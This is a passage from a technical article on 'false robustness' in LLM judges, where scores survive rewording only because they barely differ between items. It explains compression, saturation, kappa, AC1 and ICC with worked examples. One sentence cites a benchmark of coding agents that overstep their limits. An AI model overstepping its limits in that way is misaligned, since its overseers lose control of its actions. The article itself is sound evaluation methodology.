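# False robustness in evaluators: when scores survive rewording because they barely differ between items

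## Stability under rewording and the ability to tell items apart

An evaluator assigns a score or verdict to an item, as when a teacher marks essays, a formula rates readability, or a language model grades another model's answers. People often call an evaluator robust if its scores hardly change when someone rewords the item or the marking instructions. But an evaluator that gives nearly every item the same score also passes that test, and its scores carry almost no information about the items. "False robustness" is a descriptive label for this problem. Researchers use other terms for it, such as compressed output, collapse onto one label, or insensitivity.

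Most recent work concerns LLM judges, which are large language models used as evaluators. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats such a judge as a function that takes one or more items and a context (instructions, criteria, perhaps some worked examples) and returns an evaluation. The output is usually a rating on a scale, a pass-or-fail verdict, or a choice between two answers, but it can also be a ranking or a written critique. These judges have spread mainly because human grading is slow and expensive.

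### What people reword, and why

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) point out in *JudgeSense* that if two teams ask the same judge the same question in different words and get opposite verdicts, the judge is partly measuring phrasing. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) define a judge as robust if, under a fixed rubric (the written account of what earns which score), it gives consistent judgements to items that mean the same, however they are phrased.

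An item rewrite rewords the item's content and leaves the judge's instructions unchanged. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of LLM reviewers of research papers, prints several versions of a passage from its own introduction. One begins "Systematically studying such effects poses a clear methodological challenge", and another begins "A systematic study of such effects appears challenging". Each rewrite must keep the scope of each claim, its evidence, the length and the structure the same. Every version must also be in grammatical, professional English, so that a lower score cannot be blamed on mistakes.

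Whether an edit like this is harmless depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define an edit as harmless if it leaves the correct verdict under a given criterion unchanged. Moving a sentence from a formal to a casual register is harmless if the criterion is how well a claim fits its evidence, but not if it is tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it is harmless. Replacing "some" with "all" changes one word and can make a sound claim false, while rewording a whole paragraph may not affect the verdict.

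Hedges are hard to classify as style or substance. Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat more or less cautious wording as style, provided the substance doesn't change. Chen and colleagues treat removing a hedge as making the claim stronger, which a judge of overclaiming should penalise. Each choice is defensible for its own criterion, but the same edit can count as a harmless rewrite in one experiment and a real change in another.

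An instruction rewrite changes the wording of the request but not the item being judged. One pair in JudgeSense consists of "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Bellibatlu and colleagues check that both wordings in a pair offer the same set of answers and that neither asks the opposite of the other, because otherwise a judge that answered both correctly would look unstable.

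Other experiments vary the prompt in different ways. Li and colleagues reorder the descriptions of the scores, or replace the numerals 1 to 5 with letters. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use only typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They hold that a fully paraphrased or restructured prompt is in effect a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. On that view, the two factuality questions above are separate instruments, though a user who wrote one of them would be unlikely to see it that way.

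A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt is not reworded, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. Repeat agreement is how often a judge returns the same verdict when given the identical prompt twice. Measuring the effect of wording alone requires allowing for this noise.

### Sensitivity, discrimination and three ways to lose it

Rewrite sensitivity is how much scores or verdicts change under a rewrite that should not matter. For verdicts, Chen and colleagues define a judge's invariance, S, as the probability that J(x) = J(Tx), where J is the judge, x is an item drawn at random and T is a harmless edit. Rewrite sensitivity is then 1 − S. For numerical scores, one can use the average size of the shift.

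In metrology, the science of measurement, "sensitivity" has a more positive meaning. *Sensitivity of a Measuring System*, a glossary entry from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), defines it as the change in an instrument's reading divided by the change in the quantity measured. A thermometer should respond to heat but not to the colour of the wall behind it, and rewrite sensitivity is an unwanted response of this second kind.

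Discrimination is the ability to give different scores to items that differ in the quality being measured. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, it corresponds to R, the probability that J(x) ≠ J(Tx) when T is an edit that changes the correct verdict. Discrimination comes in degrees. The metrology vocabulary on NPL India's website defines the discrimination threshold as the largest change in the measured quantity that causes no detectable change in the reading. A judge also has a threshold, small or large, for how much worse an answer can get before its score changes.

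If a judge uses a 1-to-10 scale to score five answers that range from poor to excellent, scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 use most of the scale. Scores of 6.8, 6.9, 7.0, 7.2 and 7.3 show score compression, the use of only a narrow part of the scale. The order is the same, so someone who only wants a ranking loses little as long as the judge's repeat noise is smaller than the gaps between scores. Choi and colleagues describe a coarser case, in which one judge uses all the values on a five-point scale and another uses only 3, 4 and 5.

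Score collapse is compression so strong that scores no longer separate items of different quality. For example, an evaluator might give five answers of different quality all 7s, or a mix of 7s and 8s unrelated to which answers are better.

Compression is easy to misdiagnose when a judge is compared with another fallible rater. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, uses the term "scale compression" and warns that regression to the mean can produce the same pattern. Some of the essays that one human marker scores lowest are there because the marker was too harsh, so a second marker, human or machine, will on average rate that group higher. The reverse happens at the top of the scale. A judge can therefore look compressed beside human scores when it is no more compressed than a second human would be.

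Saturation occurs when scores lie so far to one side of a pass mark that rewording cannot flip the verdicts. If the pass mark is 5 and every score falls between 7 and 9, everything passes, and a rewording that moves a score by a whole point changes no verdict. The underlying scores may still rank the items well, but a user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell the items apart.

False robustness is low sensitivity to rewriting that comes from collapse or saturation rather than from tracking content. When scores or verdicts barely differ between items, there is little room for a rewrite to change them.

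### The four combinations

Stability and discrimination can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of instrument.

| Under harmless changes | Between items that differ | Everyday case | An LLM judge of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Discriminates | A working kitchen scale: 300 g of flour reads the same heaped or levelled, and more than 200 g | Paraphrases of an answer get the same rating, and a worse answer gets a lower one |
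| Stable | Does not discriminate | A thermometer stuck at 20 °C, in the oven or in the freezer | It answers "8" to everything |
| Unstable | Discriminates | A bathroom scale that shifts by 2 kg between tile and carpet, yet puts an adult far above a child | Phrasing moves ratings by a point, while good and bad answers lie four points apart |
| Unstable | Does not discriminate | A fuel gauge with a loose needle that swings at every bump, whether the tank is full or empty | Ratings follow phrasing or chance |

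Chen and colleagues use a similar image to the stuck thermometer, describing one "welded to a fixed reading". Its reading would stay the same if someone turned it upside down, wiped the glass or hung it on another nail. In metrology terms, its sensitivity is zero and its discrimination threshold is the whole range of temperatures. A test that makes only harmless changes cannot distinguish it from an excellent thermometer, because neither reading would change in any trial.

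The same holds for judges, since a judge that returns the same verdict for every input has S = 1 and R = 0. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any pair of values of S and R between 0 and 1, there is a judge that has them, so high invariance does not guarantee any particular value of R. Their construction is artificial because the judge's verdict depends on which kind of edit produced the input. The constant judge does not rely on this, and it is enough to show that a judge can have high invariance with R = 0.

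A judge that behaves like the bathroom scale is often usable. The scale's owner can always weigh on tile or average several readings, and the judge's user can average over several wordings. Such a judge is harder to recognise from verdicts alone, though. A judge that flips its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1, which looks like perfect discrimination, but it reacts to changes of content only because it reacts to every edit. For this reason, Chen and colleagues refuse to report R without an S measured on the same judge.

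### Why stability is necessary and not sufficient

Two real items nearly always differ in wording as well as in quality. If wording alone moves a judge's scores by several points, a two-point gap between two essays doesn't show which is better. Any useful measurement therefore needs some stability, and it needs more when the user wants to detect smaller differences.

Stability under rewording does not show that a judge can tell items apart. In the extreme case, a judge that always answers "8" passes every item rewrite, instruction rewrite and repeat, and it could do so without reading the item. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that their stability score allows for similar cases. Because they treat correctness as a separate question, a judge that is wrong on every item in the same way under both wordings gets the maximum score of 1.0. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean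 Reliability*, likewise separates a judge's consistency with itself from its agreement with human raters.

When choosing between two answers, a constant judge always picks "A", the first answer. An early version of JudgeSense, since withdrawn, put the correct answer first in every pair, so a constant judge was indistinguishable from a perfect one.

A stable judge can be useless even when its scores vary widely between items. For example, if a judge scores essays by length, swapping in synonyms will barely change its scores, but the differences between essays will reflect length instead of what the judge is meant to measure. This is a general failure of validity. False robustness is the narrower case in which the scores the user receives barely differ between items.

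When people use judges to rank models or filter training data, scores that barely differ between items leave the ranking to noise and cause bad samples to be treated like good ones, and a rewording test does not reveal the problem. In paper screening, such scores would harm authors, and conferences have begun to use AI output close to screening decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of 22,977 papers at the AAAI-26 conference received an AI review without a score, which was available to the people who chose which papers advanced. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists a tool that supports rejection before full review, with humans making every consequential decision.

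### Items that really are equal

Similar scores are sometimes correct. A good judge should give about the same score, perhaps 8 out of 10, to ten competent and equally complete answers to an easy question. A constant judge, which gives every answer an 8, would produce the same scores, so the scores alone can't show which judge produced them.

Medical statisticians have long dealt with a version of this problem. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) distinguishes agreement from reliability, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Agreement is how close repeated observations of the same patient or object are to one another. Reliability is an instrument's ability to tell apart the patients or objects in a particular population despite measurement error. Reliability therefore depends on how varied the population is, and even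 a good instrument will have low reliability on a group of nearly identical patients.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, applies this argument to LLM judges. A reliability coefficient from one judge under one prompt depends on both the judge and the set of items. If the items differ less in true quality, the coefficient falls, however accurate the judge is. The same is true of statistics that correct for clustered scores, such as Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what luck would produce) and the intraclass correlation (the share of score variance that comes from differences between items). Zhu recommends adding either gold labels (verdicts the tester has good reason to treat as correct) or several wordings of the instruction. Zhu adds that the spread of the items still affects any reliability ratio even with varied wordings, so the spread should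 be reported alongside the ratio.

A set of equally good items can make a good judge look collapsed when it gives ratings and unstable when it picks winners. In a forced choice between two equal answers, the judge has to name a winner although there is none. If a rewording then flips the verdict, that is not a serious fault, because neither verdict was correct. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates forced choices from scores partly because a forced choice can overstate the evidence that two answers differ in quality.

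A test of a judge needs items that the tester knows to be different. The tester can use answers with gold labels that span the scale, or deliberately damage responses. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a response so that it clearly violates the rubric but keeps its topic and structure. A reliable judge should then reverse its decision. Someone still has to confirm that the damage is real. Chen and colleagues use human annotators for this because a model could share the judges' blind spots.

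The size of the quality difference between test items also matters. A judge that can tell gibberish from a competent essay may still give the same score to a competent essay and an excellent one. If the user needs to tell those two apart, the test items have to differ by about as much as those two essays do.

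## Why clustered scores produce low sensitivity

How much a judge's scores change under a rewrite depends on both how well the judge tracks the items and how much its scores vary between them. A few lines of algebra separate the two influences.

### A score as a sum of parts

For one item under one wording, a common statistical model is:

score = average + item effect + wording effect + interaction + noise

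The average is the judge's mean score over all items and wordings. The item effect is how far this item scores above or below that average, whatever the wording. The wording effect is how much this wording raises or lowers the scores of all items alike, and the interaction is any extra effect the wording has on this item. Noise is the variation in score when the judge gets the identical prompt again. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a model of this kind for LLM judges, with further terms for the choice of judge and for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

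Subtracting an item's original score from its score after rewording cancels the average and the item effect. The wording effect remains as a shift that is the same for every item, and the interaction and noise remain as a change that varies between items. Any report should list the common shift separately. If a judge scores every reworded item one point lower, its ranking stays the same and its differences have no spread, but its pass rate may fall sharply.

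A common shift near zero doesn't show that wording is harmless either. Messing analysed 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which judges label a chatbot's replies safe or unsafe. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the benchmark's average score, but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%. The effects of wording differed between judges and largely cancelled out in the average.

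Let s be the standard deviation of the scores across items, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the mean. Let r be the correlation between original and rewritten scores. If s is the same before and after the rewrite, the standard rule for the variance of a difference gives:

Var(difference) = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

SD(difference) = s × √(2(1 − r))

If the parts of the model are independent, r is the share of s² that comes from item effects, and the rest, s²(1 − r), comes from interaction and noise. The 2 appears because the original and rewritten scores each have their own error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) has the same factor in its formula for the smallest gap between two AI systems that a benchmark can detect. It uses three runs per condition because a single run cannot separate the highest-order interaction from noise.

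### Two ways to get a small difference

The formula has two factors, and either can make the result small. For a judge with s = 2 and r = 0.95, the standard deviation of the score changes is 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63 points. For a judge with s = 0.4 and r = 0, whose scores after rewording have no relation to its original ones, it is 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57 points. Someone who compared only these numbers would choose the judge with r = 0.

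The judge with s = 2 has a total variance of 4, of which 3.8 comes from the items and 0.2 from interaction and noise. The judge with s = 0.4 has a total variance of 0.16, none of it from the items. Its scores change slightly less because it has slightly less unwanted variation (0.16 against 0.2). Dividing each change by the judge's own spread gives 0.32 for the first judge and 1.41 for the second, which ranks them correctly. For a judge that gives every item the same score, s is zero, so the change is zero and r is undefined, because computing it would mean dividing by zero.

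Psychologists have had the same problem when comparing people rather than items. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, asked why some of their field's most robust tasks are poor at telling individuals apart. One is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. According to *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science*, researchers may have favoured tasks on which people barely differ, because an average slowdown of, say, 30 milliseconds is easiest to replicate when everyone slows down by about the same amount. That lack of variation also limits how well the task can rank people.

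The raw size of the error is arguably a good measure in its own right. Examiners call s × √(1 − r) the standard error of measurement, and the rewrite difference is √2 times as large. *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, a study of British postgraduate medical exams, recommends this error over reliability when the candidates are bound to be similar, as in a second-stage exam open only to people who have passed the first. By that reasoning, a small rewrite difference would be a merit in itself.

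The reasoning works for exams because the candidates themselves are alike and a mark still represents the same amount of knowledge. When a judge scores good and bad answers within half a point of each other, each tenth of a point represents a large difference in quality, and an error of 0.57 is no longer small. Zhu's argument about reliability ratios implies that a tester can distinguish these cases only by knowing how much the items really differ.

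### Two judges and four answers

Suppose two judges score four answers, ranging from poor to excellent, on a scale of 1 to 10. They then score a faithful paraphrase of each.

| | Answer 1 (poor) | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 (excellent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, original | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Judge A, rewritten | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Judge B, original | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Judge B, rewritten | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

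Judge A changes two scores by a point each, and Judge B changes one. With a pass mark of 7, Judge A's verdict on Answer 3 changes from pass to fail, while Judge B passes every answer both times.

| Statistic | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Exact agreement | 50% | 75% |
| Verdicts that flip at a pass mark of 7 | 25% | 0% |

Judge A puts all four answers in the right order both times, although Judge B does better on every line. Judge B's original scores separate only Answer 4 from the rest, and its scores after the rewrite split the answers into two tied pairs. Of the six pairs of answers, Judge B puts only two in the same order both times. The intraclass correlation, which accounts for the spread between items, is higher for Judge A.

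The flip rate also depends heavily on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 8, the two judges' flip rates swap, even though their scores stay the same. Judge A flips no verdicts, because only Answer 4 passes either time, and Judge B flips its verdict on Answer 3.

### Agreement by luck

Exact agreement can also be high by chance when most scores are the same. Suppose a pass-or-fail judge passes each item at random with probability 0.95, whatever the item contains, and does so again independently after a rewording. It passes an item both times with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and fails it both times with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Its two verdicts therefore match about 90% of the time, although they carry no information about the items.

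If the label shares are the same under both wordings, chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares. If the shares differ, it is the sum of each label's share under one wording times its share under the other. An even split between two labels gives 50%. Messing reports a safe rate of 94% on AILuminate, and a judge that assigned "safe" at random at that rate would agree with itself 89% of the time.

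A lopsided split between passes and fails also limits how low agreement between wordings can fall. If a judge fails 5% of items under each wording, its verdict can change on at most 10% of them, and only if the two sets of failed items don't overlap. Agreement therefore can't drop below 90%.

The same sum of squares has another use. It is the probability that two items picked at random get the same score, which Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, call the tie probability. They had three LLM judges score 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats:

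| Format | Tie probability across the three judges |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.50–0.58 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.24–0.30 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.10–0.14 |

Scoring format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie probability across all the formats tested, and the choice of judge for 0.4%. If tie probability is read as chance agreement, moving from a 0-to-100 scale to accept-or-reject raises the agreement a judge can reach by luck from about one in eight to at least one in two. A difference in exact agreement between two formats therefore largely reflects the formats themselves.

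### Saturation and the ends of the scale

A verdict flips only when a rewrite moves the score across the pass mark. For the judge with s = 2 and r = 0.95, rewrite differences have a standard deviation of 0.63, so an ordinary rewrite could flip the verdict on a score 0.3 points above the mark. Flipping a score 3 points above it would take a change of nearly five standard deviations. If most scores are that far from the mark, the flip rate is close to zero, as it has been in some real rewriting experiments. This saturation is a different cause of low flip rates from collapse, and it is easier to undo because anyone who has kept the scores can move the pass mark.

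The ends of the scale can also limit how much scores change, since a score of 1 or 5 on a 1-to-5 scale can move in only one direction. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) varied the numerical range given to LLM judges. In its tests of range width, the most frequent score was always the stated maximum, though the number of scores at the maximum varied. This included the range 1.3 to 2.04, which the paper classes as stable. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) had judges score reference answers, which were good by design. Mean scores on question answering and on translation with a reference were above 4.5, which left little room for different prompting strategies to change the scores. Strategy explained only 1.2% of the score variance in that study, and some of that apparent stability may come from the ceiling.

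Scores near the top of a scale can also seem reliable because they have little room to vary. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) reports that an LLM judge's scores varied less under noisy images and high temperature when the average score was high, and concludes that the judge is stable on good work. A ceiling effect would produce the same pattern, and the high-temperature correlation (−0.443, p = 0.098) is weak evidence for either explanation.

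At the other end of the scale, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, scored 60 group travel plans, each in 55 reworded or rearranged versions. As the number of travellers rose from two to eight, the variance between versions rose from 0.59 to 1.10 for medium and good plans but fell from 0.86 to 0.25 for poor ones. They suggest a floor effect, because the poor plans scored only about 2.5 to 3.2 on average. That is plausible for the large groups, but it doesn't explain why the poor plans varied more than the better ones when there were two travellers.

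*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether limited room to move explained shifts in judges' scores on a five-point scale. Scores moved 0.124 points more for each point of distance from the ceiling, but after statistical adjustment the relationship was close to zero (−0.016). The downward shifts also persisted where the starting average was between 3.0 and 4.5, well below the top of the scale.

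### Compression and rounding

Compressing scores does not by itself necessarily lose information. Suppose we divide all of Judge A's scores by 5 and add 6. The original scores become 6.6, 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and the rewritten ones become 6.8, 7.0, 7.2 and 7.8. The mean absolute change drops from 0.5 to 0.1, so the judge looks five times steadier. But its ranking and r are the same as before, and anyone who knows the rule can recover the old scores exactly by subtracting 6 and multiplying by 5.

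Rounding these scores to whole numbers gives 7, 7, 7 and 8, which are Judge B's original scores. The rewritten set rounds to the same numbers, so exact agreement is now 100% and the mean change is zero. But Answers 1 to 3, which Judge A scored 3, 5 and 7, now all score 7, and no formula can recover their differences from the rounded scores.

Rounding hides score changes when compression bunches the scores between two rounding boundaries. If scores are instead spread evenly between whole numbers, a rewrite that moves them by 0.2 pushes about one in five across a boundary. Each of those changes by a full point, so the average change is still 0.2.

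LLM judges also round their scores without being told to. On the 0-to-100 scale, the three judges that Gondara and colleagues tested used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, and put between 74.7% and 99.6% of their scores on multiples of five. Two scores were as likely to tie as they would be on a scale with 7 to 10 equally used levels, which is still two to three times the resolution of the five-point scale.

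Some of the information lost in rounding remains in the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible score before it prints one. If it gives one answer a 100% chance of a 4, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, the most likely score is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.0 and 4.4. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *TrustJudge* that such cases exist, and use the weighted average on a finer scale instead. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of answer pairs whose scores conflicted with the judge's own head-to-head choice fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. The average can also hide differences, since an even split between 3 and 5 also gives 4.0. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise treats printed scores as a coarse version of a continuous distribution, and proves that the coarsening can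 change which score is most likely.

Compression loses information when the noise doesn't shrink with the scores. If we compress only the item effects of the judge with an item variance of 3.8 and an unwanted variance of 0.2 to a fifth of their size, the item variance falls to 0.152 and r drops from 0.95 to 0.43. The rewrite difference stays at 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the item effects. A rewording test would show no change even though the judge had lost most of its ability to rank. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) makes the same point about repeated runs, where small inconsistencies matter a great deal once scores cluster.

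### What a narrowed range can still separate

In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) worked out how far a judge can narrow its range before it gives the same score to work of different quality. They asked Google's Gemini Pro to rate 246 articles from three leading information-systems journals from 1 to 10, based on each article's introduction and conclusion. The scores ran from 6.0 to 9.6, with a mean of 8.3 and a standard deviation of 0.50.

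Their model supposes that true quality runs from 1 to 10 and that the judge maps it in a straight line onto a narrower band, from L to H. Each point of true quality then moves the judge's score by (H − L)/9. If the judge reports scores in steps of 0.1, two articles are sure to get different scores only when their true qualities differ by at least:

0.9 / (H − L)

A judge that uses the full range can distinguish items whose true qualities differ by 0.1. If its scores fall within a band three points wide, the items must differ by 0.3, and if the band is 0.9 points wide, they must differ by a whole point.

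L and H are the scores that the worst and best conceivable articles would get, so they needn't match the lowest and highest scores in the sample. To estimate them, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng assume values for the articles' true mean and minimum quality, which turns the condition into:

0.1 × (true mean − true minimum) / (8.3 − 6.0)

All the articles had passed peer review at top journals, so the assumed values are high, between 8 and 9 for the mean and between 5 and 7 for the minimum. The most demanding combination, a mean of 9 and a minimum of 5, requires a gap of only 0.17 points.

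This limit is much milder than the paper's description, "prone to poor discrimination", suggests. The formula accounts only for compression and the 0.1 step, not for wording effects or noise. With whole-number scores, the required gap would be ten times as large, at 1.7 points.

Those omissions matter for the paper's robustness check, which reran three of its four tasks (summarising, comparing and scoring articles) with altered prompts on 50 of the articles. The paper calls the results strong robustness because 39 of 58 measurements deviated by less than 5%. But some of the altered prompts replaced "quality" with "scientific value" or "comprehension difficulty", which are different criteria, so a judge that tracked content should have changed some of its scores. A 5% deviation is also not small for scores this clustered. On a mean of 8.3, it is 0.42 points, or more than four-fifths of the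 standard deviation between articles. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, an increase of that size would move an average article into about the top fifth.

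## Statistics that separate stability from clustered scores

### Spread across items

The quickest way to spot a collapsed judge is to ignore rewording and look at how one set of its scores spreads over the items. The standard deviation gives the spread in points. The share of items on the commonest score and the tie probability show how often items land on the same value. Entropy measures much the same thing in bits:

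H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of items that get a particular score, and the sum runs over every score the judge used. A judge that gives every item the same score has an entropy of 0. On a 10-point scale the maximum is 3.32 bits, for a judge that uses all ten scores equally often.

The table compares Judge A (3, 5, 7, 9) and Judge B (7, 7, 7, 8) with a judge that picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. The random judge's figures are long-run values.

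| | Judge A | Judge B | Random judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.58 | 0.50 | 2.87 |
| Share on the commonest score | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Tie probability | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 2.00 bits | 0.81 bits | 3.32 bits |

The random judge gets a wider spread than Judge A on every line without reading anything, so a wide spread alone doesn't show that a judge can tell good items from bad. A narrow spread is more informative, because scores with an entropy of 0.81 bits can carry at most 0.81 bits of information about quality. Low entropy therefore rules out fine discrimination among the items tested, although those items may have been alike.

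Entropy ignores the distance between scores. A judge that gives half its items a 7 and half an 8 has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a judge that gives half a 1 and half a 10. The standard deviation has the opposite weakness, because it shrinks when a judge's scores move closer together, even if the ranking of the items doesn't change.

### Cohen's kappa

Checking whether the spread means anything takes at least two sets of scores for the same items. For verdicts, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

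κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Observed agreement, p_o, is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. Chance agreement, p_e, is calculated from the label shares, as in the previous section. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance agreement, and negative when it is lower.

Suppose a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts on 100 items under two wordings of its instructions, and nearly everything passes:

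| | Pass under wording 2 | Fail under wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass under wording 1** | 94 | 3 |
| **Fail under wording 1** | 3 | 0 |

Now suppose that another 100 items split evenly:

| | Pass under wording 2 | Fail under wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass under wording 1** | 47 | 3 |
| **Fail under wording 1** | 3 | 47 |

The judge gives the same verdict under both wordings for 94% of the items in each set. In the lopsided set, it passes 97 of 100 items under each wording, so chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / 0.0582, or about −0.03. In the evenly split set, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88. Kappa is much higher for the evenly split set because the judge fails 47 of the same items under both wordings, while in the lopsided set the six items it fails under one wording all pass under the other.

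Real data can look like the lopsided table. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports ratings of summary form that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. For counts of the reasons for citations, which were well spread, the same study reports a linearly weighted kappa of 0.91. This variant of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

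In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file-reading violations. Its kappas were −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation, despite high raw agreement.

### The objection to kappa, and the reply

Many researchers regard such low values as a fault in kappa. *AdversaBench* (2026) cites Feinstein and Cicchetti, who in 1990 described how kappa can fall sharply when one label dominates, even if two raters agree on the hard cases. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa to show that human annotators agreed about a deliberately unbalanced set of items.

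PABAK and AC1 both change how kappa corrects for chance agreement. With two labels, PABAK sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the mix of labels, which gives 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement. AC1 keeps kappa's formula but sets chance agreement, p_e, to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of passes, so p_e is small when one label dominates.

| | Lopsided items | Evenly split items |
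|---|---|---|
| Kappa | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

AC1 is higher for the lopsided case, though nothing in that case suggests that the judge can recognise a failing item. A judge that passed 97% of items at random would also get about 0.88 on PABAK and 0.94 on AC1. These statistics may work for checking careful human annotators, but they can't detect false robustness.

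The objection is partly right. Kappa in the lopsided table depends on six items, and if one of the 94 joint passes had been a joint fail, kappa would have been 0.22. A value near zero therefore means that the test found no evidence of discrimination, which is weaker than showing that the judge has none. The remedy is to add items that deserve to fail.

Until then, reporting agreement separately for each label helps. For passes, this is twice the number of items that pass under both wordings, divided by the number of passes under the first wording plus the number under the second. The lopsided table gives 97% for passes and 0% for fails, while the even one gives 94% for both.

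Safety researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about which agreement statistic to use when verdicts are imbalanced. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used kappa because negative verdicts were expected to dominate. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) added raw agreement because, with such an imbalance, kappa could make judges look inconsistent even when their verdicts matched. Reporting both, as the second paper does, is better practice, as long as readers don't take raw agreement as evidence that the judges can tell items apart.

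The gap between raw agreement and kappa can also mislead. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, where people choose between two chatbot answers or call a tie, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best judge had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. Chance agreement would have to be about 69% to explain that gap alone, but an even mix of three labels gives about 33%. The raw figure excludes items that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

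RewardBench has two equally likely labels, so 95.6% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.91. Norman and colleagues found 0.898, so correcting for chance agreement explains most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa.

### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) does a similar job. Its simplest form, the one-way ICC, takes k scores for each item:

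ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

MSB is k times the variance of the items' average scores, and MSW is the average variance of the scores within each item. Both variances use the number of values minus one as the denominator.

Judge A's original and rewritten scores average 3.5, 5, 6.5 and 9 for the four answers. The variance of these averages is 5.5, so MSB is 11. The scores for two answers changed by a point, which gives each a variance of 0.5, and the scores for the other two didn't change, so MSW is 0.25. The ICC is 10.75 / 11.25, or about 0.96. Judge B's averages are 7, 7, 7.5 and 8, which gives an MSB of 0.458 and an MSW of 0.125. Its ICC is 0.333 / 0.583, or about 0.57.

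The ICC ranks the two judges in the opposite order from mean absolute change, which made Judge B look twice as steady. But four answers are far too few for a real test. Judge B's ICC is not clearly above zero, because its MSB is 3.7 times its MSW and a conventional 5% significance test would require a ratio of 6.6.

If a judge gives every item the same score under every wording, both mean squares are zero and the ICC is undefined. Software may treat this result as missing and drop it, which would remove the worst judge from the report. An undefined ICC caused by identical scores should count as a failure unless the items really were equal.

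One extreme item can also greatly raise the ICC of a nearly useless judge. Suppose a judge gives 99 essays a 7 or an 8 at random, and always gives 1 to a file of gibberish. Its ICC would be about 0.63, almost entirely because of the gibberish. Plotting the scores, or recomputing the ICC without the extremes, reveals the problem.

The form of the ICC also matters. The one-way form counts a uniform shift in scores as error, while ICC3 conventionally ignores it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who built a health-advice evaluator called RubricsTree at Google, report ICC3 together with the raw variance between runs. RubricsTree had a higher ICC3 and lower raw variance than an existing evaluator in all 19 conditions tested, which included different instruction prompts and temperatures. Compression alone could have lowered the variance but would not have raised the ICC.

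### Wording as its own source of error

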